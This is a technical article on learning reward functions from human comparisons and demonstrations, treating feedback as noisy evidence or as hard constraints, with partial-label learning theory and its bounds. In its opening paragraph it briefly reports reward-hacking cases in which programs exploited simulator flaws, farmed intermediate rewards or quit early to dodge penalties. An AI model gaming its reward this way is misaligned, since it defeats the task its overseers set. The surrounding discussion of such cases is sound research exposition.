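# Treating human feedback as constraints on reward instead of exact targets

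## Two ways to read a human judgment

In reward learning, a machine learning system's goal comes from people's judgments instead of from a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. It is part of reinforcement learning, where a system tries things, receives a number for how well each went, and adjusts to increase its total. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers to outcomes or actions. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its actions (or, in a language model, its words). In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks have no score, and the rewards that engineers improvise for them often lead to unwanted behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of programs that exploited flaws in a simulator, piled up intermediate rewards without finishing the task, or quit a game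 early to avoid a penalty.

So researchers ask people instead, mostly for comparisons and demonstrations. A *comparison* is a human judgment that one outcome is better than another. A *demonstration* is a behaviour or answer that a person offers as a good example. Neither includes a numerical score, so a designer has to decide how to derive a reward function from it. One way is to treat the judgment as a noisy measurement and look for the reward function that best fits all the measurements. The other is to treat it as a condition that every acceptable reward function must meet, and reject those that fail. It isn't obvious which approach stays closer to what people value.

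### One comparison, read twice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward learning with a robot in a small grid world with a rug. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: travelling on the rug, getting the rug dirty, and reaching the goal. Learning the reward means finding the three weights. Suppose a person sees two paths, A going round the rug and B going straight across it. Both reach the goal, neither gets the rug dirty, and the person picks A.

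On the noisy reading, the usual starting point is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(B)-r(A)\big)}$$

If A and B have equal reward, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, the person picks A 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three. So someone whose true reward puts A one point ahead would still choose B about once in four tries.

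To learn from such choices, the designer searches for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, a principle called *maximum likelihood*. In practice this means minimising the log loss, which adds up, over all comparisons, the negative logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward gives to the option the person actually chose:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(B_i)-r(A_i)\big)}$$

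where $A_i$ is the chosen option in comparison $i$ and $B_i$ the other. A reward that puts path A one point ahead has a loss of 0.31 on the rug comparison, and a reward that puts it one point behind has a loss of 1.31. No reward drops out altogether. One that favours the rug pays a penalty here and may earn it back on other comparisons.

The loss also keeps falling as the lead grows, to 0.13 at two points and 0.05 at three. With a single comparison, the best fit is therefore an infinitely large preference for A, unless the designer caps the weights. Inconsistent choices make the best-fitting lead finite. If the person faces the same pair ten times and picks A seven times, the best-fitting lead is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85 points.

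On the constraint reading, the person's choice means only that $r(A) \ge r(B)$. Since the two paths differ only in the rug, the weight on the rug must be zero or negative, which rules out half of all possible weightings. The weight on reaching the goal could still be anything, because both paths reach it. Each further comparison adds another constraint. The reward functions that violate none of the feedback received so far form the *consistent set*, also called the version space. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) builds a learning method on this idea, starting from the guarantee that the person's own reward is never ruled out as long as their answers are true to it.

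A reward that puts A slightly ahead of B satisfies the constraint just as well as one that puts A far ahead. In the seven-to-three split, seven answers require $r(A) \ge r(B)$ and three require $r(B) \ge r(A)$, so only rewards that make the two paths exactly equal satisfy all ten.

Demonstrations fit the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have shown, so the constraint is that the demonstrated path has at least as much reward as every other path. Because this makes many comparisons at once, a single demonstration in the rug world removes the rewards that favour the rug, those that favour dirt (some alternative paths graze the rug and soil it) and those that penalise the goal (some alternatives never get there). Nobody observes the list of alternatives, so the designer has to guess what else the person could have done, and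 a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward.

The constraint reading is the limiting case of the noisy reading as the noise goes to zero. Jeon and colleagues write the noisy version with a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better option, so that the probability of choosing an option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(c))$. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With $\beta = 5$, the person picks the better of two options 99.3% of the time when its reward is one point higher. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person never errs and the probabilities become the constraints above. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same limit to turn comparisons, demonstrations and emergency-stop presses into inequalities of one form.

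### Sets with one true member, and sets whose members are all true

The theory of learning from constraints is oldest and clearest in classification, where the thing to learn is a label and not a reward. In *partial-label learning*, also called superset learning, each training example carries a *candidate set* of labels of which one is true. A news photograph might show one face above a caption with three names. Often, as Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, point out, the only assumption is that the candidate set covers the true label. The goal is still a classifier that gives one name per face, so the learner has to work out which candidate is the true one, a step called *disambiguation*. (Whether it can succeed depends on how the wrong candidates got into the sets.)

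A set of labels can describe either a fact or what an observer knows about one, and people confuse the two because they look identical on paper. *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014) calls the first kind of set *ontic* and the second *epistemic*. Its example of an ontic set is the languages a person speaks. If someone speaks English and French, both members are correct and the set describes the fact completely. Its example of an epistemic set is an interval that contains a president's date of birth. Exactly one date in the interval is right, and the interval will shrink when the observer learns more.

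Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, argues that ontic and epistemic sets call for different kinds of learning. A model of ontic data should reproduce the sets, while a model of epistemic data should estimate the single true value behind each set. Treating a bilingual person's languages as an epistemic set would wrongly imply that the person speaks only one of them, and treating a range of possible birth dates for a president as an ontic set would wrongly imply that the president was born on all of them. Partial-label learning concerns only epistemic sets.

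Human feedback on AI systems contains both epistemic and ontic sets. If a labeller has narrowed the answer to a sum down to three possibilities, one of them is right, so the set is epistemic. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert shows two models' replies to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Many different poems could be good answers to that request, so the set of good poems is ontic. A person who writes one as a demonstration shows one member of the set without implying that the others are wrong.

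The consistent set is also epistemic, provided that some reward function describes the person, which Lambert doubts. People's preferences drift while they label, shift with the framing of the question, sometimes form cycles, and have many dimensions that a reward reduces to one number. If that is right, the consistent set may have no true member. But maximum likelihood would then also be fitting a number that does not exist, so the objection does not favour either reading.

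### Three separate choices

A designer can choose separately whether to treat evidence as strict, whether the result is a set, and whether to assume that people make no mistakes. The term "constraints" can suggest yes to all three and "noise" can suggest no to all three, but other combinations are possible.

Ways of reading a human judgment differ in how much force they give it and in whether they produce a single reward or keep every reward that remains possible. Hard evidence eliminates rewards, while soft evidence only makes them less plausible. The two differences often vary independently. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that uses soft evidence and keeps many rewards. It starts from a prior belief over all rewards, multiplies it by the probability of the person's choice under each, and keeps the whole resulting distribution. They add that this calculation is often intractable, so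 researchers approximate it or settle for the maximum-likelihood reward. Treating judgments as noisy therefore doesn't require choosing a single reward, and researchers do so largely to reduce computation.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, do the reverse, starting from hard constraints and ending with a single output. One version of their method learns rewards for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules by finding weights that satisfy every comparison by a small margin, subject to a cap on the size of the weights. Many weightings usually qualify, and the method uses all of them to choose the next question. For a new pair of outcomes, it computes the smallest and largest difference in reward across the qualifying weightings. If one is negative and the other positive, the weightings rank the pair differently,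 so a human judgment on it would be useful. In the end, the method returns just one weighting. Javanmardi and colleagues remark that it may seem odd for partial-label learning, similarly, to start from ambiguous data and produce a model that shows none of the ambiguity.

A consistent set also leaves open which of its members is likelier, so it is not just a crude probability distribution. Spreading probability evenly over the set adds information that nobody supplied. Couso and Dubois point out that "even" depends on the units. If we know only that a square's side is between one and two metres, spreading probability evenly over the side spreads it unevenly over the area.

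A designer must still choose what to assume about how people produce their feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend the Bradley-Terry model for a labeller who may be unreliable and mention more direct methods for one who is reliable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest dropping the noise when a language model supplies the labels, because the Bradley-Terry assumptions were made for humans and, they add, are flawed even for humans. A designer who treats feedback as hard evidence still has to make assumptions of this kind. For example, when a person switches a robot off, the natural constraint is that stopping was at least as good as carrying on, but that holds only if the person knew what the robot was about to do.

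Developers of language models mostly combine soft evidence, a single output and the Bradley-Terry model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides the training that follows pretraining on large amounts of text into three parts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations. Preference tuning then uses comparisons, either to fit a reward model that scores the language model's answers or, in direct preference optimisation, to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. The last part is reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks the answers, such as a unit test for code, and human judgment enters only through whoever wrote the check.

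Comparisons are still used, even as that last part has grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the jobs of its crowd workers. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", even though labellers often give finer answers; for early Claude models, they used an eight-point scale. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a bare comparison may hide how strong the preference was.

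### Four tests of faithfulness

Deciding which reading helps a model learn values more faithfully requires a definition of "faithfully". Four tests cover most of what people seem to want.

- The true reward is kept. Whatever the learner has thrown out, it should not have thrown out the reward that describes the person.
- The remaining set is small. A learner that rules out nothing passes the test above and is useless.
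- Regret is low. *Regret* is how much true reward is lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.
- Remaining doubt is reported. If the feedback leaves a question open, whoever uses the system should be able to find that out.

The tests on truth and size resemble those used in conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives sets of possible labels instead of single ones. Its users judge a method by how often its sets contain the true label and how small the sets are on average, and these two goals conflict. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that the sets from their most cautious method contain the true label at least as often as promised, but they move to other methods because those sets are usually larger than necessary.

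Regret has to be tested separately because a reward can predict people's choices well and still produce bad behaviour. The regret from learning $\hat r$ when the true reward is $r$ is $J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi_{\hat r})$, where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\pi_r$ is the best policy under $r$. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that training a reward to match comparisons and then using it to train a policy can leave the policy suboptimal. This can happen in the rug example. A learned reward with negative weights on both the rug and the goal agrees perfectly with the person's choice of path A, but a robot that acts on it stays off the rug and never goes to the goal.

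That robot also shows why reporting uncertainty is useful. One comparison leaves the sign of the goal weight completely undetermined. The set of weightings consistent with that comparison includes both signs, and a probability distribution over rewards would spread across both, so either the set or the distribution could prompt another question. A single fitted weighting doesn't show that the sign is still unknown.

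Of these tests, only regret compares single rewards and sets of rewards on equal terms, though for a set it also depends on how the system chooses among the remaining rewards. A single reward is a set with one member, so it automatically passes the size test but almost never contains the exact truth. A large consistent set may be harmless, since doubling all three weights gives a different reward function with the same best path.

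## When candidate labels are enough to learn from

Collecting constraints only helps if they eventually rule out the wrong answers. The sharpest results on when they do come from partial-label learning.

### Superset error and the ambiguity degree

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its hidden true label, and $s$ is its candidate set. The wrong labels in $s$ are called *distractors*. The learner picks a classifier from a set $H$, called the hypothesis class. For example, $H$ could be every function that a given neural network can compute with some setting of its weights.

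What we care about is a classifier's true error, the probability that its prediction $h(x)$ differs from $y$. The learner can't measure that, so it has to make do with the *superset error*, the probability that the prediction falls outside the candidate set:

$$\text{Err}(h) = \Pr(h(x) \neq y), \qquad \text{Err}^s(h) = \Pr(h(x) \notin s)$$

Every superset error is a true error, because the set contains the true label. But a classifier that predicts a distractor makes a true error that doesn't show. The learner in this theory returns whichever classifier in $H$ makes the fewest superset errors on the training examples, and if several tie it may return any of them. (Counting errors is hard to optimise directly, so practical methods use a smoother loss function.)

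Some candidate sets make the task hopeless. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, give a case with three possible labels where every set has two members and label 1 is always one of them. The data look the same whether label 1 is right every time or never. To exclude such cases they introduced the *ambiguity degree*, which later papers write as $\gamma$:

$$\gamma = \sup_{(x,y):\,p(x,y)>0,\;\; \ell \neq y} \Pr(\ell \in s \mid x, y)$$

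If the candidate set for an input and its true label were drawn many times, each wrong label would appear with some frequency. The ambiguity degree $\gamma$ is the highest such frequency over all inputs and wrong labels. At $\gamma = 0$, no wrong labels appear and the problem is ordinary classification. At $\gamma = 1$, a wrong label accompanies the true one every time, or almost every time, for some input.

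The size of the candidate sets matters less than their variety. With ten labels and three distractors drawn at random each time, each wrong label appears in a third of the sets where it is wrong, so $\gamma = 1/3$. If there is only one distractor but it is always the same label, the sets are smaller but $\gamma = 1$.

If a classifier makes a mistake on some input, the mistake shows up as a superset error with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Cour and colleagues conclude that

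$$\text{Err}(h) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\text{Err}^s(h)$$

for any classifier, and they show that nobody can improve the factor without further assumptions. A superset error of 3% therefore guarantees a true error of at most 6% when $\gamma = 0.5$, but only of at most 30% when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Cour and colleagues tried the idea on the television series *Lost*. A screenplay lists who is in a scene but not which face is whose, so every face gets the whole list as its candidate set. Two characters who shared all their scenes would be impossible to tell apart. Most characters appear with different people in different scenes, and over 16 episodes the method misnamed 6% of faces when choosing among 8 characters and 13% when choosing among 32. Since $\gamma$ is a worst case, a single pair of minor characters who always appear together would raise it to 1 and make the bound useless. They therefore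 also prove a version that sets aside a small fraction of difficult cases, computes $\gamma$ on the rest, and adds that fraction to the bound.

### How many examples it takes

The inequality above concerns error over all possible inputs, and a learner only has a finite sample. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, worked out how large the sample must be. Suppose that $H$ contains a classifier with no true error, that there are $L$ labels, and that $\gamma < 1$. Let

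$$\theta = \log\frac{2}{1+\gamma}$$

Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's classifier has true error below $\varepsilon$ once the number of examples exceeds

$$n_0 = \frac{4}{\theta\varepsilon}\left(d\left(\log 4d + 2\log L + \log\frac{1}{\theta\varepsilon}\right) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right)$$

Here $d$ is the *Natarajan dimension* of $H$, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that can each be assigned two different labels so that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each input, some classifier in $H$ outputs the chosen labels. Fitting one set of choices on those inputs is no evidence of having learned anything, because $H$ can fit them all. The theorem requires $d$ to be finite.

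Ambiguity affects the bound only through $\theta$. The factor $1/\theta$ is about 2.4 times as large at $\gamma=0.5$ as at $\gamma=0$, and about 13.5 times as large at $\gamma=0.9$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, $\theta$ is roughly $(1-\gamma)/2$, so halving $1-\gamma$ roughly doubles the data needed.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs and, in the worst case, each wrong label it predicts is in the candidate set with probability $\gamma$. One random example then rules it out with probability $0.1 \times (1-\gamma)$, and it remains consistent with 100 examples with probability $(1 - 0.1(1-\gamma))^{100}$. The last column of the table gives $n_0$ for a class with $d = 10$ and ten labels, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

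| $\gamma$ | $1/\theta$, relative to $\gamma = 0$ | Chance that the bad classifier survives 100 examples | $n_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003% | 6,600 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.6% | 17,000 |
| 0.9 | 13.5 | 37% | 109,000 |
| 1 | unbounded | 100% | no finite value |

At $\gamma = 0.5$, a hundred examples are nearly enough to rule out one bad classifier. The theorem requires thousands because the examples must rule out every bad classifier in $H$. If $H$ held a thousand equally bad classifiers, an average of about six would remain after the first hundred examples. The bound also covers every possible distribution of inputs, so most real problems should need fewer examples than the theorem requires.

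### Where the bound comes from

The proof follows the standard argument for ordinary classification, with one new step. A classifier is bad if its true error is at least $\varepsilon$. The perfect classifier makes no superset errors, so the learner always returns a classifier that makes none on the training examples. It can fail only if some bad classifier also makes none on those examples. There may be infinitely many bad classifiers, so adding up the probability of this for each one may not give a useful bound on the learner's chance of failure.

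Liu and Dietterich instead imagine a second sample of the same size $n$, with the true labels visible. When $n > 8/\varepsilon$, a bad classifier that fits the candidate labels in the first sample has probability at least one half of making at least $\varepsilon n/2$ true errors on the second. So it is enough to bound the chance that some classifier fits the first sample and errs that often on the second. Only the predictions on these $2n$ inputs matter, and a class of Natarajan dimension $d$ can label $2n$ inputs in at most $(2n)^d L^{2d}$ ways.

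The new step deals with one such labelling. We pair each example in the training sample with one in the second sample, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether the two swap places. All the examples come from the same distribution, so swapping changes no probabilities. Suppose the classifier gets exactly one example in a pair wrong. Half the time the mistake lands in the second sample, where it can't rule out the classifier. Otherwise it lands in the training sample, where it goes undetected with probability at most $\gamma$. So the probability that this pair fails to rule out the classifier is at most $(1+\gamma)/2 = e^{-\theta}$.

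In the worst case there are $\varepsilon n/2$ such pairs, so the survival probability is $e^{-\theta\varepsilon n/2}$. We multiply this by the number of labellings, double it to account for the imagined second sample, and require the result to be below $\delta$, which gives $n_0$. At $\gamma = 0$ the bound matches the known one for ordinary classification.

### Mistakes that never show

The ambiguity degree takes no account of which mistakes the classifiers in $H$ can actually make. Suppose that whenever the true label is 1, the candidate set sometimes has no distractor but for certain inputs always includes label 2. Then $\gamma = 1$. If no classifier in $H$ ever gives label 2 to an input whose true label is 1, though, the confusion never arises and the learner can still find the truth. Liu and Dietterich concede that their example of this kind isn't very realistic, but it led them to a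 more general condition:

$$\eta = \inf_{h \in H:\ \text{Err}(h) > 0} \frac{\text{Err}^s(h)}{\text{Err}(h)} > 0$$

A classifier's mistake is detected when the label it predicts lies outside the candidate set. Let $\eta$ be the smallest share of mistakes detected for any imperfect classifier in $H$. If $\eta$ is positive and the Natarajan dimension is finite, the learner succeeds with enough data. The proof turns the task into a binary problem of predicting whether the true label lies outside the candidate set. Each classifier in $H$ answers "yes" when the label it predicts is outside. Standard theory for binary classification then gives a sample size that brings the superset error below $\eta\varepsilon$, and therefore the true error below $\varepsilon$. Every mistake is detected with probability at least $1-\gamma$, so $\eta \ge 1-\gamma$. This means $\eta$ is positive whenever $\gamma <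 1$, and sometimes when $\gamma = 1$.

A matching impossibility result covers the case where $H$ contains a classifier with some true error but no superset error. No amount of data will rule this classifier out, because it always ties with the perfect classifier, so the learner may return it. The same thing happens when a wrong reward violates none of the feedback a person could give. Every finite class either contains such a classifier or has a positive $\eta$, so the two results together cover all finite classes. Neither result covers an infinite class in which the ratio of superset error to true error gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it.

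Neither $\gamma$ nor $\eta$ is easy to check, since both depend on the hidden labels. Liu and Dietterich found a condition for grouped data that can be checked from the candidate labels alone. An example of such data is photographs of $r$ people with captions that list exactly who is present. They assume that a face's appearance depends only on whose face it is. Learning then works if, for any two names, some captions include the first without the second and some include the second without the first. If each case occurs in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of captions, the share of mistakes that show is at least $\alpha/r$.

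This all applies to a learner that minimises superset error, but a different learner can sometimes do better with the same data. Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, discuss a problem with two labels. Examples of label 1 sometimes get the set {1} and otherwise {1, 2}, while examples of label 2 always get {1, 2}, so $\gamma = 1$. A classifier that always answers 1 has zero superset error, so minimising that error can't rule it out. But suppose a learner also knows that 30% of true 1s get the set {1}. If 15% of the examples of some kind have that set, the learner can work out that half of that kind are truly 1s.

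In general, this reconstruction works when the matrix of probabilities linking labels to sets has a left inverse, so that the frequencies of the labels can be calculated from the frequencies of the sets. Yoshida and colleagues prove that $\gamma < 1$ guarantees this with two or three labels, but not with more. The reconstruction also relies on knowing the real figure, whether that is 30% or something else. A correct model of how people produce their labels can therefore recover something that the constraints alone leave open, but an incorrect model would give the wrong proportions.

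### Labels that are numbers

Rewards are numbers, and the ambiguity degree is often too strict for numbers. Suppose a person can only give an interval that extends a fixed distance on either side of the right value. A value slightly too high then lies in every interval along with the right value, so $\gamma = 1$ however narrow the intervals are. But a prediction that is slightly too high may be good enough.

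Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, get around the problem by using the smoothness of the functions in $H$. If a function can change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between inputs, then an interval at one input also constrains the function's values at nearby inputs. Suppose the interval is 2 to 6 at one input and 5 to 9 at another input one unit away. The function is at least 5 at the second input, so it must be at least 4 at the first, which narrows the first interval to 4 to 6. With more data, part of the error in their bound vanishes. The rest depends on how informative the intervals are and how smooth the functions must be. The result therefore guarantees a value close to the truth, whereas the classification theorems guarantee exact recovery. It holds even if $H$ doesn't contain the true function.

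### A perfect classifier and a set that is never wrong

The theorems for classification assume that some classifier in $H$ has no true error (*realizability*) and that the candidate set always contains the true label. Liu and Dietterich list removing each assumption as an open problem.

Without realizability, the learner can prefer the worse of two classifiers. Suppose the first is wrong on 10% of inputs, and its wrong labels never appear in the candidate sets. The second is wrong on 15%, but its wrong labels appear as distractors 90% of the time. Their superset errors are 10% and 1.5%, so the learner picks the second. The inequality of Cour and colleagues still applies, because it holds for any classifier. It implies that, given unlimited data, the learner's true error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the lowest true error in $H$, which is a factor of ten at $\gamma = 0.9$.

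One remedy is to make $H$ so large that it surely contains the truth, as people do when they train large neural networks. But the Natarajan dimension then becomes so large that the sample bound is useless. Seo and Huh (2020), in *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning*, trained networks with around 100,000 parameters on around 10,000 partially labelled examples, too few for the theorem to guarantee anything. The gap between true error and superset error still shrank as they added data. They suggest that gradient training favours simple functions, and that fitting the distractors isn't simple because the network has to memorise them one by one. That seems plausible, but it explains the result after the fact and doesn't provide a bound.

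The assumption about the sets is more fragile. If the true label is missing from 20% of them, the chance that the perfect classifier makes no superset error on 100 examples is about two in ten billion. A learner that discards every classifier with a superset error would almost certainly discard the right one. A learner that merely counts errors can cope, under a condition due to Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*. For every input $x$ with true label $y$, and every wrong label $\ell$, they require that

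$$\Pr(y \in s \mid x, y) - \Pr(\ell \in s \mid x, y) \ge c$$

for some fixed $c > 0$. The true label has to be in the set more often than any particular wrong one. If it is there 80% of the time and no wrong label is there more than 60% of the time, then $c = 0.2$, and the classifier with the lowest superset error is still the right one. When the true label is always present, $c$ is just $1-\gamma$ and the condition reduces to the old one.

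Tolerating such errors requires more data. To halve the guaranteed error, their general bound needs about four times as many examples, while Liu and Dietterich's theorem needs roughly twice as many. The general bound still assumes realizability.

This condition is a special case of what they call *separation*. Their theory allows any signal that depends on the true label, including a noisy label or a rating. The learner has a collection of candidate accounts of how labels produce signals, one of which is correct. At a given input, each account assigns each label a probability distribution over signals, so the collection gives each label a family of possible distributions. Separation holds if the true label's family is always at least a fixed distance from the family of any wrong label that $H$ could predict, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions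 differ). A learner that fits both the classifier and the account by maximum likelihood then succeeds. If separation fails, some choice of inputs and signals makes the problem arbitrarily hard.

One example has three labels and two possible signals, and the first signal appears with probability 10%, 50% or 90% depending on the label. Both signals are possible under every label, so a learner that treats them only as strict constraints can't rule out any label and learns nothing. A learner that knows the three probabilities can still recover the labels from how often each signal appears.

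Wang, Ning and Roth also consider feedback from two sources. If neither source separates two labels, pooling the sources doesn't help unless the learner knows something that links them. Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question with unknown error rates. If the learner knows that the first annotator is more accurate by some margin, then the true answer is the one the first annotator gives more often than the second annotator does. Pooling can do harm if the learner loses track of who gave which answer.

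### One signal for several inputs

So far each input has had its own candidate set, even if other inputs had the same one. But people often give a single judgment about several things together, as when they compare two answers. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies this with pairs of handwritten digits. The learner sees two images and the sum of their digits, and has to learn to read single digits.

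We can't use the ambiguity degree to show that this task is learnable. If the digits are 0 and 1, the wrong reading "1 and 0" always fits their sum, so $\gamma = 1$ when the labels are pairs of digits. The task is still learnable because the same classifier reads both images and the digits also appear in other combinations.

The condition that replaces $\gamma < 1$ looks only at inputs that share a label. Suppose one signal covers $M$ inputs. For any two different labels, $M$ copies of the first must give a different signal from $M$ copies of the second. Sums pass, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8. Products pass as well. A signal that reports only whether two binary labels differ does not pass, because two 0s and two 1s both count as "same". A classifier that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere would then be wrong on every input and never contradict a signal. (Knowing that 1s make up a tenth of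 the inputs would be enough to expose it, since the swapped classifier would find them nine times out of ten.)

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning under every distribution of inputs. They assume that the inputs are independent draws, that one classifier handles them all, and that $H$ contains a classifier that never contradicts a signal. The condition is necessary because all the inputs might be copies of one image. It is sufficient because a classifier that sometimes misreads one label as another will eventually make that mistake on all $M$ inputs of an example, and its labels will then contradict the signal. Such examples are rare, so the number of examples in their bound grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^M$. If changing the label at some position always changes the signal, as in a sum, one mistake is enough and the growth falls to about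 $1/\varepsilon$. Products lack such a position because a single zero makes the product zero whatever the other digits are.

If the two images have separate classifiers, both classifiers can again be wrong every time and still get every sum right. For example, if the first image is always a 1 and the second always a 7, the classifiers can label them 7 and 1. The theorem for this case therefore has to assume that no classifier under consideration is wrong all the time.

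In their experiments they also hid the rule, giving the learner weighted sums without the weights. From 4,000 pairs of digits, three existing systems learned to read single digits with 96% to 98% accuracy. Ordinary training on 8,000 individually labelled digits, the same number of images, reached 96%. Two other systems reached only 9% and 40% with 10,000 pairs. With four digits to a sum and 10,000 sums, the best accuracy was 51%, or 78% when the system was first trained on 16 labelled digits. When the learner was given the weights, accuracy stayed above 98% even with ten digits to a sum.

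## How a learner finds the true label among the candidates

Practical methods minimise a smoother loss instead of counting superset errors, and they fall into two families. *Averaging* methods treat every candidate as an equally good answer, while *identification* methods look for the most likely candidate and train on it.

### Two losses on one example

Suppose a language model's answer can be rated poor, fair or good, and the right rating is good. The penalty for a wrong rating is one point for each step between it and the right one. Eight annotators each give a candidate set. Five can't tell which rating is right, so they include all three. The others give {good}, {fair, good} and {poor, good}.

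An averaging learner scores a prediction by its mean cost over the candidates in each set, and an identification learner scores it by its smallest cost. If the prediction is fair and the set is {fair, good}, the mean cost is 0.5 and the smallest is 0. These are the scores over all eight sets:

| Prediction | Averaging | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| poor | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| fair | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| good | 0.81 | 0 |

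The averaging learner wrongly predicts "fair" because averaging over the sets from the five annotators who couldn't tell favours the middle of the scale, even though those annotators gave no information. The identification learner correctly predicts "good", the only rating that appears in every set.

*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) gives this example with abstract labels instead of ratings. It points out that a cautious learner, which scores each prediction by its largest loss over the candidates, would also predict "fair". In the paper's tests on classification data, averaging and identification did equally well when the distractors were uniform. Identification did better when only examples with the most common true label had distractors.

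Scoring by the smallest cost means using the loss

$$L(z, s) = \min_{y \in s} \ell(z, y)$$

where $z$ is the prediction, $s$ the candidate set and $\ell$ the ordinary cost. This is the *optimistic superset loss*, also called the *infimum loss*. If every wrong answer costs one point, it is just the superset error.

Hüllermeier argues for this method with the example of fitting a straight line to measurements known only as intervals. Some choices of values within the intervals lie close to a line, and others zigzag. If we believe the true relationship is a line, the first kind is more plausible, so we can use the model to disambiguate the data while fitting it to them. The method assumes this belief is correct, so if the true relationship is curved, the learner will still pick the values that make it look straight.

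### A preference for labels that don't vary

Many different patterns of true labels could have produced the same candidate sets. Cabannes and colleagues choose the pattern in which the label varies least for a given input, and they prove that this amounts to minimising the infimum loss. Suppose half the annotations for a certain kind of image are "feline" and half are "orange with black stripes". The images could be a mixture of cats, lions and striped orange cars, or they could all be tigers. The learner chooses tigers because the label is then the same for every image.

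The infimum loss recovers the right answer if all the candidate sets that can occur for an input have exactly one label in common, and that label is the one an ordinary learner trained on the true labels would predict.

People's opinions can easily break these conditions. Suppose that 60% of annotators consider a kind of answer "good", 40% consider it "poor", and nobody considers it "fair". To hedge, nine in ten add "fair" to their own rating, and the rest give their rating alone. "Fair" then appears in 90% of the sets, "good" in 60% and "poor" in 40%. An identification learner predicts "fair", which is never right, and more data only makes that prediction more certain. Averaging also leads to "fair". The learner fails because the true label varies while the distractor stays the same, not because the distractor always accompanies the true label (the ambiguity degree here is 0.9).

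When labels don't vary, learning can be very fast. Cabannes, Bach and Rudi (2021), in *Disambiguation of Weak Supervision leading to Exponential Convergence rates*, study a learner that first picks one candidate for every training example, so that similar inputs get similar labels, and then trains on its picks as if they were true. They make three assumptions:

- Every input has close neighbours once there is enough data.
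- For each input, one label is in every candidate set, and any other label is there with probability at most $\gamma < 1$.
- Inputs with different true labels are at least some fixed distance apart.

Take an input and $k$ neighbours that share its true label. A wrong label can pass for the truth only if it is in all $k$ of their sets, which has probability at most $\gamma^k$. With $m$ labels, the chance that any wrong label survives is at most $m\gamma^k$. For ten labels and $\gamma = 0.5$, twenty neighbours bring this down to about 1 in 100,000. The full bound on the expected excess error after $n$ examples is

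$$A(n+1)\,e^{-np/16} + A\,m\,\gamma^k, \qquad k < np/4$$

where $p$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random input falls close enough to be a useful neighbour, and $A$ depends on the costs. Since $k$ can grow in proportion to $n$, the error falls exponentially. Earlier proofs under the same assumptions gave errors that shrink like $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1/4}$, so that halving the error takes four or sixteen times the data. At an exponential rate, it takes roughly a fixed number of extra examples.

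Cabannes and colleagues consider the assumption about the sets to be the strongest one. If annotators describe each image by its shape or its colour at random, the two kinds of description together can identify a pig. But a dataset may combine one source that records only shape with another that records only colour. If the sources cover different images, no amount of data will supply the missing shape or colour for each image.

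### Why identification starts with averaging

The 2021 paper also shows that an objective that rewards settling on one label per input can't be convex. Training can therefore get stuck in a poor solution, and the result depends on the starting point. According to *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021), modern identification methods all behave like averaging methods early in training. If averaging goes badly, they start from the wrong guesses.

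Averaging works badly with log loss, the usual choice for neural networks. For the set {fair, good}, the average loss is 0.69 if the network gives each label a probability of 50%, 1.20 if it gives them 10% and 90%, and 2.31 if it gives them 1% and 99%. The penalty grows without limit as the network becomes confident in either label, so a large network ends up memorising the whole set.

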